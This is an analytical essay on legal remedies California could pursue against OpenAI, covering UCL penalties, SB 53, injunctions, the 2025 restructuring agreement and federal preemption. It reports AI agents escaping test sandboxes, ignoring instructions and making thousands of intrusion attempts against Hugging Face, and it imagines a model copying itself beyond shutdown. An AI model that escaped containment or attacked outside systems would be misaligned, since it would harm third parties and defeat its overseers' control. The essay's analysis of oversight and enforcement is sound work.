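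OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain says this framework largely covers models deployed outside the company, while the older Preparedness Framework also covers models deployed internally. If that reading is right, a prosecutor would find it harder to argue that the missing July monitors breached the framework enforceable under SB 53. The state could instead argue that the framework was inadequate, because SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use.

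California's legislature has since passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. The version that a California State Assembly committee analysed would create a state commission to set standards for AI auditors and suspend those that failed to meet them. Verifiers should also be able to pay for computing without relying on the goodwill of the company they are investigating. METR took no fee for its inquiry into the July attack, but the work used $400,000 worth of AI model credits that OpenAI paid for, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That doesn't mean the findings were biased.

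Independent inspectors are also hard to find because few people have the necessary expertise. One contributor to the Carnegie report now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and one of its advisers at OpenAI. A state that wants inspectors who understand frontier models will probably have to hire from the companies they will inspect and set strict rules on conflicts of interest.

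### What a violation costs

Suppose the state proves its case. The penalty depends heavily on which law it uses.

| Law | Who can seek the penalty | Maximum | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's UCL | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | A judge decides what counts as one violation |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | Penalties apply only to large developers, and few escapes are reportable |
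| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | Few escapes are reportable |
| FTC order | Federal government | About $53,000 per violation of an existing order, with each day of a continuing failure counted separately | Usually no penalty for the conduct that led to the order |

Although SB 53's $1 million penalty is much larger than the UCL's $2,500, a developer might owe nothing under SB 53 for failing to report 80 escapes that injured nobody, because it might have had no duty to report them.

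The FTC has less power to recover money than its reputation suggests. Scott Tucker ran a payday-loan business that misled borrowers about what they would have to repay. The FTC won a court order for $1.27 billion, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the part of the FTC Act the agency had used allowed injunctions but not the recovery of money. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, which generally requires it to win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

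Refunds to ChatGPT customers after a containment failure might be small. An FTC order would matter more if the developer later broke it. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it.

The UCL total could be trivial or substantial. California has sued two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. It wants up to $2,500 from each for every proven violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Two ways of counting give very different results:

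- 80 losses of control × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000
- 17,600 recorded actions against Hugging Face × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $88 million

The first figure is no more than the cost of the credits for METR's inquiry. *Not For Private Gain* puts the foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion, so even $88 million is less than 0.05% of that.

The trial judge, not a jury, would decide what counts as one violation. Counting escapes makes sense if the unlawful practice was running tests without proper controls, but the state would have to show that each escape was a violation and not only an agent ignoring an instruction. Counting individual actions is harder to defend because most of those at Hugging Face achieved nothing, and a company shouldn't owe twice as much because its agents tried twice as many passwords. The foundation could also argue that it ran no tests, which would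 halve either total if the judge agreed.

The deception claim could lead to a much larger penalty. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who had heard the false claims. If OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers about its testing, the maximum penalty for two defendants would be $5 billion.

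A judge could impose less than the maximum. The UCL requires the court to consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, as well as the defendant's wealth. In the pelvic-mesh case against Johnson & Johnson, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations of two consumer laws and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. The appeal court threw out some of the violations, mainly because the state hadn't proved what salespeople said in conversations with doctors. The federal and state constitutions also forbid excessive fines, which would be OpenAI's best defense against a penalty in the billions.

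### What a judge could order

Paying $88 million would not stop OpenAI from running its next hacking test the same way, but an injunction could. A judge could require monitors and isolated machines, and could order OpenAI to stop a test as soon as an agent leaves its sandbox, keep the logs, report each escape to the attorney general and warn anyone whose systems an agent has entered. SB 53 does not require developers to warn victims, so an order could protect outsiders better than the statute does, but it would apply only to OpenAI.

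The state might be able to get an injunction before trial. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a public body seeks an injunction that a statute authorises and shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could overcome this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. It would be more likely to succeed against an order halting all its training than against one about monitoring hacking tests.

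An order's wording could determine whether it takes effect during an appeal. In California, an appeal automatically suspends most injunctions that require someone to act, but not those that forbid conduct. An order to install a monitoring system might therefore have no effect for a year or more, while an order not to run cyber tests without working monitors might apply at once. However, an appeal court would consider what the order does as well as how it is worded.

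Because judges can't read thousands of agent transcripts, the court could appoint an independent expert to inspect the tests at OpenAI's expense. The parties could return to court to settle disputes or update the order as the technology changed. One model is the 2019 Facebook order, which required an outside assessor to review the company's privacy programme every two years and Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally every quarter. If a senior executive had to certify hacking tests in a similar way, they would have to ask whether the monitors were on.

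The statutory fine for intentionally violating a UCL injunction is modest, at up to $6,000 per violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a year of unmonitored testing might cost about $2.2 million. A judge can also hold the company or its managers in contempt, and can jail someone who refuses to obey the order, holding them until they comply. Jail is a much more serious threat to an executive than a fine the company could easily pay.

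### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California also has leverage over OpenAI because its attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. OpenAI needed him not to oppose the reorganisation of its business in 2025. In return, he obtained what the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes as concessions to make sure that safety came first.

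The signed terms, in California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), are unusually relevant to internal tests:

- On safety and security issues, the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews safety practices in both the development and deployment of models, and can require precautions or halt a release.
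- Senior company officials must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to certain major changes, including a change of control or moving its headquarters out of California.
- San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes.

The state can use the meetings to ask about tests without a subpoena, and the committee can use its powers even when a model has no customers. If documents showed that OpenAI had resumed testing in July to keep up with competitors despite a known danger, the state could argue that the board or its committee had put profit ahead of the mission. The state would need evidence that directors were involved, because the restriction applies to them and an engineer may have made the decision alone.

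The committee seems to have used some of its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and says it is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures. The committee's authority to stop a release is of little use if nobody tells it what went wrong in testing.

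The agreement has no penalty clause. A court could order OpenAI to comply with it, but unwinding the whole restructuring would disrupt investors and employees who had relied on it, so a judge would probably look for a less drastic remedy. The agreement also does not apply to Anthropic, Google or Meta.

California brought its November case under the UCL and nuisance law, not under the agreement. Suing the nonprofit as well as the company could still make the agreement useful. A settlement could give the Safety and Security Committee its own staff, require its approval for dangerous internal tests and set penalties for ignoring the committee.

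### Whether Washington could stop the states

Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft preemption legislation. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force must persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

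The FTC made a new argument on 1 July 2026 in a proposed policy statement on accuracy in AI systems, which the law firm Steptoe summarises. The FTC reasons that people expect an AI system to pursue the goals they give it, and normally to be accurate. A developer that secretly steers the answers towards another goal may therefore be deceiving customers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC says federal law may override a state law that requires such deception.

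The statement mainly targets rules like Colorado's original AI law, which was meant to prevent discriminatory results. It would be a weak defence against a containment order, because keeping monitors on during a test doesn't make ChatGPT's answers less accurate, and a company can easily comply with both the order and the statement. Steptoe notes that the statement doesn't itself preempt any state law, that clear disclosure to users may avoid the supposed conflict, and that courts may reject the statement's theory.

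A federal statute barring states from regulating frontier models would be a bigger threat, and SB 53 would be an obvious target. The UCL and nuisance law would be safer because they apply to every business, but California could no longer base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main frontier AI bills would override stronger state laws, so for now the risk comes from other proposals and from what Congress might add during negotiations.

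The law on nuclear power suggests that a preemption statute could let states keep seeking damages but deny them injunctions, their best remedy. Federal regulators have almost complete control over nuclear safety, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the US Supreme Court held that this didn't stop a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law for a worker's contamination with plutonium. A state order telling the plant how to handle plutonium would have been much harder to defend. An AI company could similarly argue that a judge who uses nuisance law to set rules for sandboxes is regulating frontier models.

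### After a catastrophe

All these remedies depend on a court and a solvent company still existing after the failure. Penalties, like damages, are subject to the judgment-proof problem, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

A judge can jail someone for failing to obey an injunction only if they are still able to obey it. If a model had copied itself onto thousands of computers around the world, OpenAI's executives could truthfully say they had no way to switch it off, and the court could do little more than order them to help look for the copies.

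The same judge could have stopped the test a week earlier. But the evidence then might have been that a few agents had reached the internet and hurt nobody, and the company's lawyers would have called the danger speculative.
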